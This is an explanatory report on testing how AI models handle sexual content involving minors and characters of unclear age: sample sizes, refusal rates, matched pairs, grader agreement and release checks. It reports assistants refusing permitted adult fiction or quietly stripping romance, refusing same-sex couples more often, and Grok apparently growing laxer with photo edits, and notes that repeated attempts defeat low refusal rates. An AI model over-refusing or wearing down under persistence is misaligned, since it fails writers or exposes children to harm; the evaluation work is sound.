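OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, has a separate category for sexual content involving minors. OpenAI measured the share of replies that didn't break its policy, both on a standard set of requests and on a harder set based on difficult conversations with real users. In its cards for later models, OpenAI warns that error rates on the harder set don't represent ordinary use, because it chose cases that earlier models had handled badly. The category combines obvious minors with any unclear cases, so the scores don't show how well the model handles ambiguity. OpenAI's recent image results are even less specific because they combine sexual content about adults and minors.

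Google has published less. It reported in its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro that the model had met the company's launch thresholds for child safety, but it didn't give the thresholds or the scores. Readers therefore can't tell from the card how strict the thresholds are or how many harmless requests the model refuses.

None of these results is specific to characters of unclear age. Readers also can't use the companies' scores to compare their models, because each company chose its own requests and its own definition of a good reply. It would help to have one score for requests in which careful readers disagreed about a character's age, and another for requests with clearly adult characters who are students, look young or live with their parents.

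### What a clean result can prove

A test with no failures doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If a system fails at a rate of *p* and each of *n* trials is independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians usually ask which failure rate would make a clean result happen only 5% of the time. Setting the probability to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

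A developer needs ten times as many trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is ten times lower. After 300 such trials, the true rate could still be about 1%. After 3,000, it could be about 0.1%, and ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000.

Anthropic gives no margin of error for its models' 100% scores, probably because the usual formula produces a margin of zero when there are no failures. But it gives one for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which scored 99.88%, plus or minus 0.15 percentage points. If that is an ordinary 95% interval, the score is based on about 2,000 replies. If Fable 5 gave the same number of replies, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.15% despite its perfect score.

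Even that may be too optimistic, because similar requests aren't independent. If the 2,000 replies came from about 300 requests translated into seven languages, and the model treated each translation the same way, the test would have only about 300 independent trials. The highest failure rate compatible with the results would then be about 1%.

A common adjustment for groups of related requests is

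effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where *m* is the number of requests in each group and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose a team writes 30 situations and has a model produce 100 versions of each. If *ρ* is 0.5, its 3,000 requests are worth only about 59 independent ones, and a clean result is compatible with a failure rate of about 5%. The team would learn more by writing 300 different situations with ten versions of each.

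### Why failure counts mislead

An adversarial test contains the requests a team thinks are most likely to cause failures, so a 4% failure rate on the test doesn't mean the assistant would fail on 4% of users' requests. A random sample of real conversations would give a better estimate of everyday performance, but it might contain almost no prohibited requests. A developer needs both kinds of test and should report their results separately.

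The Technology Coalition gives the example of 500 harmful outputs, which would be half of 1,000 attempts but only 0.005% of ten million. A rising count can also mean a team has become better at finding problems. Comparing two versions is fair only if both received the same requests under the same conditions, which may not have been true of the tests before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens.

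A low failure rate for each attempt can still give poor protection against a persistent user. If an assistant accepts 1% of prohibited requests at random, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer should measure how often the assistant accepts a prohibited request on the first attempt and how often it does so at least once over many attempts. Repeating each request also shows where the assistant's answer depends on chance.

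### Reporting both errors

An assistant that refused everything would score 100% on any test containing only prohibited requests. A developer has to publish its false positive and false negative rates together, for the same version of the system and the same settings. Otherwise the developer could reduce one error rate between two tests by increasing the other without anyone noticing.

Researchers have built benchmarks for excessive refusals. Röttger and colleagues' *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process, and 200 unsafe requests for contrast. Cui and colleagues' *OR-Bench* (2024) contains about 80,000 automatically generated requests that a model might wrongly refuse. One of its ten categories is sexual content.

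These benchmarks are useful for general problems, but a good score doesn't show that an assistant treats adult characters fairly. A model may answer a question about killing a computer process and still refuse to write a romance between two postgraduate students. The developer needs its own set of permitted requests, including many with misleading signs of youth. The developer should also distinguish full refusals from partial ones, as *XSTest* does, because an assistant that quietly removes the romance from a novel about adults hasn't fully helped the writer.

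### Matched cases

Matched cases are as useful for testing as for training, because average scores can hide inconsistent decisions. Suppose a test contains 200 pairs of stories that are identical except for one fact that changes a character from an adult to a minor. An assistant that refuses every request gets half the 400 stories right but none of the pairs. The share of pairs in which both answers are correct is therefore a better measure of whether the assistant responds to the relevant fact.

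Other pairs should differ only in something irrelevant to age, such as whether a couple is two women or a man and a woman, and the assistant should give the same answer to both. Suppose it is tested on 500 such pairs. It refuses both stories in ten pairs, only the story about two women in 20, and only the other story in five. It therefore refuses stories about two women twice as often, at 6% compared with 3%, though the difference might look small.

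The 25 pairs with different answers are the evidence of unequal treatment. If the assistant had no bias, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time.

### When graders disagree

Every score also depends on who decides which replies are acceptable. Two graders can agree on most replies and still disagree about most of the possible violations. Suppose they review the same 1,000 replies and each marks 50 as violations, but only 20 of those are the same replies. They agree on 940 of the 1,000 replies, or 94%, but on only 20 of the 80 that at least one of them marked as a violation, or 25%.

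Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Both graders accept 95% of replies, so they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance. The observed agreement is 94%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. With so little agreement beyond chance, a change in the failure rate from 5% to 4% might reflect a change of graders.

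Automated graders can distort a low failure rate even more. Suppose an assistant fails on 0.1% of requests, and the grader catches 90% of those failures but wrongly marks 1% of good replies as bad. The reported failure rate will be about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten of the reported failures will be mistakes. People therefore need to review the replies the grader flags. They also need to check a random sample of those it passes, because a grader that can't recognise a childlike portrayal will make an assistant with the same weakness look safe.

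When a character's age is unclear, the graders should judge it before they see the assistant's reply, since a confident reply could influence them. As in training, if the graders disagree about a character's age, it counts as unclear.

### Before release and afterwards

A developer should be able to confirm each of these points before it releases a new assistant or a major update:

- **Legal approval:** Lawyers have approved the tests for every country involved, and testers know when to stop.
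- **Accidental output:** A trained person is available to secure and report illegal material, and staff can get support.
- **Coverage:** The tests include prose, long roleplays, edits and every type of image the product can make, in all its main languages.
- **Unclear ages:** These cases have their own score, separate from obvious minors and obvious adults.
- **Both errors:** The team has set limits for false negatives and false positives before seeing the results, and the system meets both.
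- **Sample size:** The number of independent cases is large enough to support the failure rate that the company claims.
- **Consistency:** The assistant changes its answer when a relevant fact changes, and keeps it when only an irrelevant detail does.
- **Layers:** The team has tested the model and each classifier separately, as well as the finished product.
- **Graders:** People have checked the automated grades, and the company reports how often they disagreed.

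If the system exceeds one of its limits, the company can delay the release or leave out the feature that failed, for example by launching a writing assistant without image editing. The company shouldn't raise the limit after seeing the score, except for a reason it would have accepted beforehand.

The tests need repeating after any significant change to the model, system prompt, classifiers or written rule, and when new features are added. Memory, for example, can bring in a character's age from an old conversation, and photo editing can extend the problem from invented people to real children. A new law or a launch in another country may also change which tests are lawful.

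Other warning signs appear only once the system is in use. The company should investigate if refusals suddenly rise or fall, if more appeals succeed, or if complaints concentrate on one group of writers. It should also investigate if the system becomes much more willing to grant a type of request, as Grok apparently did with edits to other people's photographs. The Technology Coalition recommends adding new forms of misuse to later tests, and the company should add successful appeals too.
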